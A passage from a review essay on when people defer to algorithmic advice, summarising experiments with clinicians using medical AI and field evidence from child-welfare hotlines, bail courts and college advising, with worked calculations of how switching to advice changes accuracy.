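Research on medical care seems to contradict the idea that unusual cases increase an algorithm's influence. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use health care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", a concern that an AI is less able than a human to account for a patient's own characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted AI care more strongly.

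In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied to critics that people do not always reject medical AI, and that resistance to it is one consideration among several, along with cost and performance. A patient who prefers a doctor to an equally good program may therefore still choose a program that is clearly better.

More importantly, the decision is about these patients, whereas the claim about unusual cases concerns the person who makes the decision, who is usually someone else. Longoni and colleagues tested two changes that bring a participant closer to a doctor's position. The resistance disappeared when the care was for another person, and also when the AI only supported a human's decision. Both conditions hold for a doctor who reads a program's label during a colonoscopy, so the study gives no reason to expect that doctor to resist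 the label. It therefore doesn't conflict with the claim, but it doesn't support it either, because people who don't resist advice don't necessarily defer to it more.

Feeling unique also differs from having an unusual case. A patient with a common ear infection may feel that no program could understand it, though the training data contain thousands of similar cases, and a patient with a very rare disease may believe it is a cold. Longoni and colleagues measured how unique people felt, so their results are little evidence of how people respond to rare cases. Later interviews show that doctors sometimes set a program's advice aside because a patient is atypical, but the doctors base that judgment on the patient's condition and history.

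Doubt and a sense of being unique can have opposite effects when people decide about their own care. If someone asks a chatbot whether a rash needs treatment, doubt should make them follow the answer more closely, and feeling unique should make them follow it less. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, so a chatbot that asks about age and medical history may weaken it without being any more accurate for unusual patients.

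NYU Stern quotes Bonezzi's suggestion that physicians should "verify and endorse" an AI's recommendations to make patients more receptive. This reassurance would be justified only if physicians noticed when a case was unusual for the AI. If physicians followed the AI's advice in those cases too, patients would become less suspicious when they had the most reason to be suspicious.

### Unusual for the person, the algorithm or both

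A simple formula gives the harm or benefit of following advice in each combination, if a doctor's errors and a program's are independent and the doctor switches at the same rate whether the program is right or wrong:

change in share of correct decisions = switch rate × (program's accuracy − doctor's accuracy)

Suppose the doctor is right in 80% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and the program is right in 90% and 50%. Suppose also that the doctor feels sure about familiar cases and switches to the program's answer in 40% of disagreements, but feels unsure about unfamiliar cases and switches in 80%. These switching rates are close to those of the most and least confident students in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

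| The case is unusual for | Doctor's accuracy alone | Program's accuracy | Switch rate | Change in correct decisions per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 90% | 40% | +4 |
| The doctor only | 60% | 90% | 80% | +24 |
| The program only | 80% | 50% | 40% | −12 |
| Both | 60% | 50% | 80% | −8 |

Most experiments on advice use cases that are ordinary for both the person and the algorithm. Liu and colleagues' familiar cases are of this kind, and participants would have done better on them by following the AI more often.

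Deferring to the program does the most good when a case is unusual only for the person, such as a trainee seeing a common type of growth for the first time. None of the experiments on unusual cases tested this situation directly, but the experiments on doubt suggest that the trainee will follow the program more, as they should.

Young defendants and short biographies were unusual only for the AI, since most people have met many young adults and read many short texts. In the doctor example, cases that are unusual only for the AI do the most harm in the table, because the doctor gives up good answers for bad ones. A warning should also help most in these cases. If it lowered the switch rate from 40% to 10%, the loss would fall from 12 correct decisions per 100 cases to 3.

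Evidence on cases that are unusual for both the person and the algorithm is very limited. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) comes closest, with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, they were no less accurate than people without help, probably because few people could answer those questions anyway. Low confidence is only a rough sign that a case is unusual, because models can be overconfident about unusual cases.

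The order of harm in the table depends on how inaccurate the program is on cases unfamiliar to it. If its accuracy on those cases were 40%, following it would lead to 16 fewer correct decisions per 100, whether or not the case was also unfamiliar to the doctor. If its accuracy were below 40%, the loss would be larger when the case was unfamiliar to both the program and the doctor, because an unsure doctor follows the program twice as often.

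The table also compares following the program only with deciding alone, but a doctor who feels unsure may have a better choice, such as ordering another test or asking a specialist. Suppose a specialist would be right in 90% of the cases that are unusual for both the doctor and the program. A doctor who sees the program's suggestion and doesn't ask for help gets 52% of them right, which is 38 fewer correct decisions per 100 than the specialist would make, and 8 fewer than the doctor would make alone. The film experiments, in which access to an AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, suggest that seeing a suggestion could keep doctors from asking for help.

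## Experiments with doctors and nurses

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, shoppers or online volunteers with no training in the task. Doctors and nurses are trained, and they often have to decide when the evidence is unclear. They may therefore judge better when to doubt themselves, or they may trust their own judgement so much that advice barely influences them. Few experiments have measured both how sure clinicians were and how often they followed an AI. The most detailed is by Reverberi and colleagues, on growths that doctors find during colonoscopies.

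### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the AI

Ten of the 21 doctors were experts with at least five years of colonoscopy experience, and the other 11 had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. In the first session the program only drew a green box around each growth, and in the second it also labelled the growth. The doctors diagnosed 77% of the growths correctly without the labels and 80% with them. The labels were right in 85% of the cases where the doctors could make out a clear answer.

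The program did not display a confidence level, but its label could change during a clip, such as from "adenoma" to "non-adenoma" or "no-prediction". The doctors rated how confident the program seemed, using the same four levels as for their own confidence. They apparently based this rating on how steadily the label stayed the same.

The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the label 1,524 times, and they switched to the label in 69% of these disagreements.

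| Level of confidence | Doctors' accuracy without labels | Switch rate, by doctor's own confidence | Labels' accuracy | Switch rate, by AI's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64% | 70% | 67% | 28% |
| Low | 69% | 74% | 72% | 44% |
| High | 81% | 67% | 86% | 83% |
| Very high | 85% | 60% | 91% | 89% |

Doctors switched more often when they were unsure, but the AI's apparent confidence had a much larger effect. The switch rate was 10 percentage points higher when doctors were least confident than when they were most confident, and 61 points higher when the AI seemed most confident than when it seemed least confident.

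Doctors had reason to give the AI's apparent confidence somewhat more weight than their own, but not as much more as they did. If the doctors' errors and the AI's were independent, the accuracy figures imply that the AI's label was right in 76% of disagreements when doctors had very low confidence in themselves, and in 49% when they had very high confidence. By the same calculation, the label was right in 38% when the AI's apparent confidence was very low and in 75% when it was very high. The doctors' own confidence should therefore have affected their decisions about three-quarters as much as the AI's, but its effect was only about a sixth as large.

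The timing of the ratings probably exaggerates this contrast. Doctors rated the AI's confidence in the same sitting as their final diagnosis, so a doctor who had just accepted its label may have remembered that confidence as higher than it was. They had rated their own confidence at least two weeks earlier, and a doctor who was unsure then may have felt sure when seeing the clip again.

The gap between the sessions causes a more serious problem, because unsure doctors would have changed some diagnoses without any advice. Suppose doctors who watch a clip twice without labels reverse 30% of their unsure diagnoses and 15% of their sure ones. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who reverses a diagnosis that differed from the label then agrees with the label. The switch rate would therefore be 15 points higher for unsure doctors even if nobody had looked at the labels. The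 largest difference in switch rates in the experiment, between low and very high confidence, was 14 points.

Seeing the clips a second time cannot plausibly explain an overall switch rate of 69%, so the labels clearly influenced the doctors. But no group saw the clips twice without labels, so it is impossible to say how much of the small effect of doubt came from the advice. Second looks may also explain part of the link between switching and the AI's apparent confidence. Steady labels were more often right, so doctors who disagreed with them were more often wrong and might have noticed their mistake the second time anyway.

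An experiment on ear disease gives some idea of how often doctors change their minds for no visible reason. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images, first alone and then three months later with an AI's answer on the screen. In 801 readings the first diagnosis matched the AI's, yet doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis in 33 of these, or about 4%. The researchers attributed this to ordinary variation in how a doctor reads the same image. The figure would probably have been higher if the AI had not been confirming the first diagnosis.

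The steadiness of an AI's markings was also a useful sign of their quality in an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, showed 22 doctors videos in which an AI coloured suspicious areas. The colouring had stayed in place for more than three seconds in 82% of cases where doctors changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 38% of cases where they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. This does not necessarily mean that doctors followed steady markings more often than unsteady ones.

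### Too little weight and too much

Reverberi and colleagues concluded that the doctors in their study combined their own opinions with the AI's roughly according to Bayes' rule. Kovach and colleagues describe a less encouraging study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), which compared several models of how radiologists revise their beliefs about what an X-ray shows. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight compared with their own reading and treated it as independent of what they already knew, although both came from the same image.

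These mistakes can have opposite effects on confidence. Suppose a radiologist is 70% sure that an X-ray shows pneumonia, and an AI that is right 80% of the time agrees. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, it should multiply the odds by four, raising the radiologist's confidence to 90%. If the AI's answer is based only on the same shadow the radiologist saw, confidence should stay at 70%. In the second case, a radiologist who treats the evidence as new but only doubles the odds ends up 82% sure, which is too confident even though they gave the supposedly new evidence too little weight.

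Other radiologists followed wrong advice very often, though experience gave some protection. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. An AI suggested a rating for each of 40 cases, and 12 of its suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

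In an earlier experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. People within each group differed in ways an average would hide. Of the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both X-rays with wrong advice and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Of the other physicians, 42% were wrong on both and 17% were right on both.

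Gaube and colleagues told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the same advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no clear difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. Much of the harm from wrong advice occurred on X-rays with problems in places that doctors are known to overlook, such as behind the heart. A doctor can overlook such a place without feeling any doubt, so advice can strongly influence decisions on hard cases even when the doctor feels sure.

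Radiologists can underuse an AI and still accept many of its mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of its disagreements with a radiologist, who follows it in 60% of them but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The radiologist ends up right in 58% of the disagreements, when always following the AI would have made them right in 90%. They also accept 60% of the AI's wrong answers. This radiologist will look too trusting in an experiment that deliberately includes many wrong answers, but too stubborn in one that compares how often they follow the advice with how often it is right.

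Anchoring may also have played a part in Gaube and colleagues' results, because the physicians saw the advice together with the X-ray.

### Does experience stand in for confidence?

Researchers record clinicians' years of experience more often than their confidence. Inexperience is a useful sign of doubt only if experienced clinicians are more confident, and if that confidence is why they follow advice less.

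In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience. The dermatologists judged 24 skin lesions by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign". They then saw where an AI placed each lesion on the same scale and could move their slider again. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate. They treated a dermatologist's first answer as confident if it was near either end of the scale.

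The dermatologists rarely changed their answers, and their average weight on advice was about 0.1. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they corrected it only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 14% of the time. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 79%. The counts of right and wrong answers depend on the researchers' cutoff, however. A doctor who moved from 35 to 42 on a benign lesion counted as misled, although both ratings lean towards benign.

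The dermatologists ignored nearly all the advice, while the colonoscopy doctors in Reverberi and colleagues' study switched in 69% of disagreements with the AI. Differences in procedure may explain the gap. The dermatologists had placed their slider moments before and could see it next to the AI's. The colonoscopy doctors started afresh after two weeks or more, and their switch rate includes changes they would have made without the advice.

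*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment, in which 21 clinicians, about half still in training, decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each clinician read four sets of patient notes, two with an AI's suggestion.

The table compares more and less experienced clinicians in five experiments. The figures for Roser and colleagues come from their published counts.

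| Experiment | Confidence of the more experienced | Accuracy without AI, most experienced first | Response to the AI, most experienced first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberi and colleagues | Lower | Experts higher | Experts slightly less influenced |
| Küper and colleagues | Higher | No clear difference | Less weight on advice with more experience |
| Roser and colleagues | Higher | 71%, 68% | Followed right advice in 28% and 38% of disagreements, wrong advice in 28% and 29% |
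| Yi and colleagues | No data | 79%, 65%, 54% | Switched in 66%, 84% and 80% of disagreements |
| Leroy and colleagues | Higher | 68%, 65% | Wrong in 2 of 6 and 4 of 4 decisions when the AI was wrong |

More experienced participants were more confident in three of the four experiments that measured both experience and confidence. In the fourth, by Reverberi and colleagues, the experts were less confident than the other doctors, but the labels still influenced them slightly less, so confidence cannot explain that difference. The researchers suggest that the experts had less to gain because they were already nearly as accurate as the AI.

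More experienced dermatologists tended to be more confident and more resistant to advice, but not more accurate. If they resisted because they felt sure, their skill on these images did not justify that resistance. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than experience, because more confident dermatologists also tended to be more accurate.

In the ear experiment, the three professors switched less often than the ten residents, as one would expect if more experienced doctors were more confident. The junior residents do not fit this pattern, because they were much less accurate than the senior residents, and so had more reason for doubt, but switched slightly less often (80% against 84%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). They were also poor at choosing when to reject the AI's answer. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in 8 of 48 cases, compared with 14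 of 30 for the senior residents. Perhaps the senior residents knew enough to recognize a good answer even if they had not thought of it themselves.

Experience may also change which errors clinicians try to avoid. In Reverberi and colleagues' study, experts accepted wrong "adenoma" labels more often than the other doctors did. The researchers see this as prudence, since missing an adenoma is usually worse than removing a harmless growth. In Yi and colleagues' study, professors similarly changed some correct findings of no middle-ear disease to a diagnosis of disease after seeing the AI's answer. Such changes count as over-reliance, but some may come from reasonable caution.

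Skill at the particular task may help doctors reject an algorithm's wrong suggestions more than years of practice do. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021), 50 general practitioners (GPs) diagnosed ten skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. Those who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, were better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers. The GPs' age made little difference.

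Yet skill does not always protect people. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older kind of program for detecting disease on images. The program raised the detection rate of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered that of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points.

The comparisons in the table also include very few experienced people. Roser and colleagues had four experts, Yi and colleagues had three professors, and Leroy and colleagues' result for wrong advice comes from ten decisions. In one of the two autism cases with wrong advice, the researchers also accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. Inexperience is at best a rough sign of doubt, so a researcher who wants to know whether doubt increases an AI's influence has to ask clinicians how sure they are.

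### Hard cases and trust in the advice

Clinicians may doubt the AI as well as themselves when a case is hard. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short descriptions of patients, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it and said how hard the case would be to diagnose without AI. Their trust was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale for cases they found harder.

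This is compatible with the claim that people follow advice more on hard cases, because people can trust advice less and still follow it more. Suppose a nurse expects to be right in 80% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and expects the AI to be right in 85% and 70%. The nurse trusts the AI less on hard cases but has more reason to follow it there, because its expected advantage over the nurse grows from 5 percentage points to 20. The best weight to give advice likewise depends on how accurate it is compared with the person's own judgment.

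Choudhury and colleagues related difficulty to trust rather than to acceptance, and they did not collect participants' diagnoses before showing them the AI's, so their result does not show how difficulty affects the AI's influence. Participants also rated difficulty on the same screen as the recommendation, so a strange recommendation may have made a case seem harder. Trust was also a weak guide to behaviour, since participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

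In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was smaller on the cases that participants found harder, and larger among participants with more than ten years of experience. So difficulty may also make it harder to tell good advice from bad, as it did when people estimated the size of crowds.

The GPs' experiment provides some evidence that advice is less influential on hard cases. Micocci and colleagues classed five of the lesions as everyday cases and three as uncertain, and the AI was right about all eight. Its answers raised the GPs' accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8% on the everyday lesions, which removed half of their errors. On the uncertain lesions, where the GPs had more errors to correct, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 54%, which removed only about a quarter of the errors. Three lesions are too few to be conclusive, and the researchers, not the GPs,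 decided which ones were uncertain.

### When deferring on a hard case is right

The AI was wrong about the other two lesions, and the GPs' accuracy on those fell from 46% on their own to 22%. Deferring would have helped on one set of hard lesions but did harm on this one, which they also found hard, so the GPs could not use difficulty to decide when to defer. They needed to know how good the AI was on each kind of lesion.

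On some hard simulated cases, AI is now right far more often than generalist physicians. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported a study published in *Science* that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with such physicians. Both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI did about as well (80%) and the physicians did better (47%).

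If the physician's and the AI's errors are independent, then when only one of them is right, it is the AI about 90% of the time in very hard cases and about 82% of the time in more typical ones. A physician should therefore defer to this AI more readily on the very hard cases. As in the situation described earlier, these cases are unusual for the doctor but apparently not for the algorithm. The comparison measures how much physicians could gain by deferring, not how often they would defer. The AI's advantage might also be much smaller over a specialist in the relevant disease than over a generalist.

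Other cases are hard for both doctors and the AI. Most of Roser and colleagues' doctors misjudged 10 of the 96 videos. Four of these showed cancer or changes that can lead to it, and errors on such videos often went with unsteady colouring, a sign that these were hard for the AI too. Doctors who rely on the AI when in doubt may find it unreliable in those cases. Reverberi and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, since doctors switched in only 28% of disagreements when the AI's answer seemed very uncertain. Doctors would not have that signal if the AI gave wrong answers with no visible uncertainty.

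Doctors can also ask for help, an option that most of these experiments leave out. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) included it in a mock intensive-care ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The 38 doctors chose drug and fluid doses for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw an AI's recommendation, which was unsafe for two of the six. They said whether they wanted a second opinion both before and after seeing the recommendation.

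Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation and in 57% after they saw an unsafe one. So advice did not reduce requests for help the way it reduced "I don't know" answers in the film experiments. Junior doctors wanted a second opinion more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%). Doctors said they would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations from taking effect, or 92% if those who asked for help are included.

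The doctors who moved furthest towards the unsafe doses also tended to ask for a second opinion. A study that recorded only their doses would have missed this safeguard. But these results may be too favourable, because the unsafe doses were extreme and so easier to recognize than a plausible wrong diagnosis. The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

### What simulated cases leave unknown

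No patient could be harmed in these experiments, and no participant risked a lawsuit or a complaint. If fear of blame makes people follow advice, the lack of consequences matters most when they are unsure. Real consequences might make an unsure doctor follow an AI that reports cancer, since ignoring it would be hard to defend later. They might also make the same doctor reject an AI's report of no cancer and order a biopsy. An experiment without consequences cannot show how strong either effect is, and the two could offset each other in an average over both kinds of advice.

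Wrong advice was also unusually common, making up 11 of the 21 recommendations in the nurses' experiment, 12 of 40 in the mammogram experiment and two of six on the mock ward. The nurses also learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right. People who see mistakes this often have good reason to stay alert. A doctor whose program errs once in 200 cases might stop checking, and would then catch a smaller share of its errors. Researchers also often choose or invent the wrong advice themselves, so it may be more persuasive or more absurd than a real program's mistakes.

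Many participants also had less information than they would have at work. The ear specialists and trainees saw single still images and took a median of three seconds over each, though they had up to a minute. The dermatologists could not touch the skin or ask how long a mark had been there, and the colonoscopy doctors could not move the camera for a better view. Clinicians who can gather more evidence may settle their doubts without the AI's help, so these experiments may overstate how much they would rely on it. The experiments may also understate that reliance, because busy doctors may not have time to look again.

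## Evidence from systems in use and from interviews

Records from courts, clinics and public agencies cover thousands of decisions that affected real people, which no experiment with simulated cases can offer. But organizations keep these records to run their services, and the records usually lack the information most needed to study influence.

### What records of real decisions can and cannot show

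The main thing missing from records of systems in use is the decision that the person would have made without advice. A typical record holds a program's recommendation and the final decision, so it shows how often people depart from the recommendation but not the switch rate. As with the unfamiliar defendants in the experiments, people may depart from a program more often in unusual cases only because they would have disagreed with it more often to begin with.

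Records also rarely show how sure anyone was. A researcher could instead compare unusual cases with ordinary ones, but these differ in other ways too. A patient with a rare combination of illnesses is often sicker, often has a longer file and often gets more of a senior doctor's time, and any of these differences could change how much the doctor relies on a program.

Decisions also determine which mistakes can be seen. A court can learn whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have committed one if released. Researchers can avoid some of these problems when an accident or an office routine creates something close to an experiment.

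### College advisers who knew more than the software

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied student advisers at Georgia State University, where software estimated how much support each student needed. A randomized trial assigned 520 students who enrolled in 2016 to specially trained advisers, who used the software's alerts, reviewed degree plans and met students regularly. Another 517 got the usual advisers. The first group had better grades after four years and a higher graduation rate after six. The benefits were significant at only one of the eleven institutions in the trial, Georgia State, so the software alone probably doesn't explain them.

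The special advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 actions they took in each, such as telling a student to see an instructor. The researchers wanted to know whether the advisers chose these actions using information that the software lacked. For example, an adviser might send only one of two students with the same recorded grades, test scores and family finances to careers counselling. If the adviser had no other relevant information and the counselling had no effect, the two students should do equally well afterwards on average. If they don't, the adviser knew something more, the counselling had an effect, or both.

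Five kinds of action were related to students' later results in this way. The advisers' notes also mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. For one student whose medical condition made long walks impossible, the adviser found a timetable with classrooms close together. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly used such knowledge to target about two-thirds of their actions well.

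The researchers say "plausibly" because they also prove that records of actions and results cannot establish expertise by themselves. Suppose students whom advisers send to their instructors later get lower grades than similar students. The meetings may have done harm, or the advisers may have noticed who was struggling and helped them somewhat. The numbers could be identical in both cases, so the researchers also read the notes.

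The researchers could not obtain the software's past risk estimates, so they could not check whether advisers departed from the algorithm when they had information it lacked. An adviser who heard about a family emergency may have been helping a student whom the software had already flagged. An alert also indicates only that a student may need support, so an adviser who chooses an unusual kind of support hasn't overruled it.

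### Child-welfare workers and miscalculated scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a more direct test. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the child would be removed from home or that someone would report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

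For a time, the program wrongly read parts of some families' histories as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

| Score shown to the worker | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| High enough to require approval not to investigate | Any | 66% |
| High enough to require approval not to investigate | Too low to require it | 57% |
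| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | Same as shown or lower | About 30% |

When scores were too low, workers overrode them in mostly the right cases. Among the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated these reports less often than correctly scored ones only when the displayed score was near the top of the scale. Even there, they investigated 57% of the reports that the program had wrongly flagged, although some of these may have warranted investigation for reasons the score doesn't measure.

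Workers may have produced this pattern without noticing the errors. Even a worker who never looked at the score would investigate more of the underestimated reports, because those families were at higher risk than others with the same displayed score.

The workers did change their decisions after the program arrived. They still investigated about 45% of all reports, but they investigated 71% of those that deserved the highest scores, up from 58%. They investigated these high-risk reports about equally often whatever score the program displayed. If high displayed scores had caused the whole increase, the rate should have stayed near 58% for the high-risk reports displayed with low scores. Perhaps workers began to search the county's records more carefully once they had the program, or perhaps the reports with wrong scores differed in some other way.

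Workers in Allegheny County were well placed to catch mistakes because they had heard the call, could open a database that still held the family's correct history, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

The families were also not unusual cases for the program, because its training data included many similar families. Its predictions were wrong because it received wrong information. When a case is unlike anything in the training data, the prediction can be wrong even when the information is correct, and a worker who checks the database will then find no error.

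### Bail judges who overrule a working program

Bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States did much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined how these judges used a program that predicts whether defendants will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The program recommends release for most defendants and jail for those with the highest risk of a new arrest. The 2023 version of the paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to jail.

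A judge may overrule the program because they predict risk differently or because they want to release more or fewer people. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those released miss court or are arrested. If releasing the 80% with the lowest scores would reduce that figure to 13%, the judge's choices raised the rate by 3 percentage points. A judge who was more lenient than the program but ranked defendants in the same order would not raise the rate in this comparison.

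The comparison requires an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The court's rota assigned judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so different judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers extrapolated from how those defendants behaved when free.

The judges' departures from the program raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and that nearly 70% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. That would mean the jailed defendants were less risky on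 average than the released ones, though the 14.7% estimate is uncertain by about a percentage point either way.

Most of these judges therefore did not depart from the advice in the right cases. The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent offences, so they are unlikely to be explained by judges caring more about violent crime than about missed court dates.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the program. The published version of Angelova and colleagues' paper reports the same split. The better judges overruled the program about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used, but they seem to have made better use of other facts. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which did much to predict risk. Their release rate also fell by 5.6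 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The better judges' rate did not fall after such cases. Years of experience did not predict which group a judge was in, which is another reason not to use experience as a measure of skill or confidence.

Nobody recorded how confident the judges were when they overruled the program. If they felt sure, most of them felt sure in the wrong cases. But an unsure judge might also jail someone against the program's recommendation, because a mistaken release would be more embarrassing than a mistaken detention.

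Elections offer some evidence that judges think about such embarrassment. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of misconduct changed little. Public scrutiny explains this pattern better than doubt does, because judges are unlikely to lose confidence in their own judgement for only a few weeks. This resembles Albright's explanation for Kentucky, where recommendations seem to have protected judges from blame.

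The results from Allegheny County and from the bail court are compatible. The hotline workers were using a malfunctioning program and had access to the correct information. The bail judges' program worked, and they generally decided based on a short report before speaking to the defendant. People may be fairly good at resisting a faulty score and still make worse decisions when they try to improve on a sound one.

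### Asking for advice and following it

Hotline workers and bail judges received scores whether they wanted them or not. Many newer programs give advice only when someone asks, so the user decides both whether to ask and whether to follow the answer. Doubt may affect only the first decision. For example, an unsure doctor may consult a program more often but be no more likely to follow its suggestions.

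Having to ask for a program's advice also changes which cases enter the records. Suppose doctors would disagree with a program in 100 cases, and feel sure in half of them. They switch to its answer 30% of the time when sure and 70% when unsure. If the program always displays its answer, they switch in 50 cases, a rate of 50%. If they have to ask, and do so in 10% of the cases where they feel sure and 50% of the others, they see its answer in 30 cases and switch in 19, a rate of 63%. The advice looks more influential, although it changes fewer than half as many decisions.

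Clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi, Kenya, introduced a program that lets clinicians press a button to send their notes on a patient to GPT-4, a language model, and receive comments on the diagnosis, tests or treatment. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, counted 258,106 visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians used the program in about 22% of these visits, and the share rose from 4% at the start to 47% by the end. Doubt can't explain most of this increase, because the clinicians surely did not become so much less confident in eight months. In interviews, they said they were sceptical at first but came to trust the program with training and support from colleagues.

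Doubt seems to have mattered more for when staff used the program. The researchers gathered the views of 42 staff, mostly clinicians. Six used the program only for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision. But 18 described relying on it across many tasks, so using it only when in doubt was not the most common habit.

The researchers also mapped the steps of a consultation. If a case looked familiar, a clinician might not open the program. Those who did open it used their own knowledge to decide whether to accept its recommendations. The program's logs recorded whether clinicians opened it, but not whether they accepted what it recommended. Clinicians rated only 31% of the responses and gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of those, but they may have liked a response because it confirmed a decision they had already made.

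Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will not ask for help they need. If a clinician would be wrong in ten cases but feels unsure in only six of them, a program that gives advice only on request cannot correct the other four. Showing advice automatically would cover those four, but it would also expose the clinician to bad advice in cases they would have got right alone.

Advice can also influence a decision without anyone following it, and a switch rate does not measure that influence. Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 interview-based and similar studies of programs that analyse patient data such as test results. Clinicians who disagreed with a program sometimes asked a colleague, ordered a test or examined the patient again. Similarly, in the mock intensive-care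 experiment, more doctors wanted a second opinion after seeing an unsafe recommendation.

### What clinicians say about inexperience and atypical patients

The same review is the main source for the idea that clinicians value advice most where they have little experience, but this finding comes from only two of the 21 studies. In seven studies, clinicians thought such programs would be most useful to junior staff, but a senior doctor's opinion about who needs help doesn't show that junior staff follow the advice more. In three studies, clinicians said a program could be very helpful when they did not know the patient or could not talk to them, for instance on a night shift. A doctor in that position may be unsure even if the case is ordinary.

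Some evidence also suggests that people are less influenced by a program when they have little doubt about their own judgement. In four of the studies, some clinicians were so confident that they disregarded the program completely. These numbers count the studies that reported a behaviour, not the clinicians who showed it, and fewer than half of the studies concerned programs already in use.

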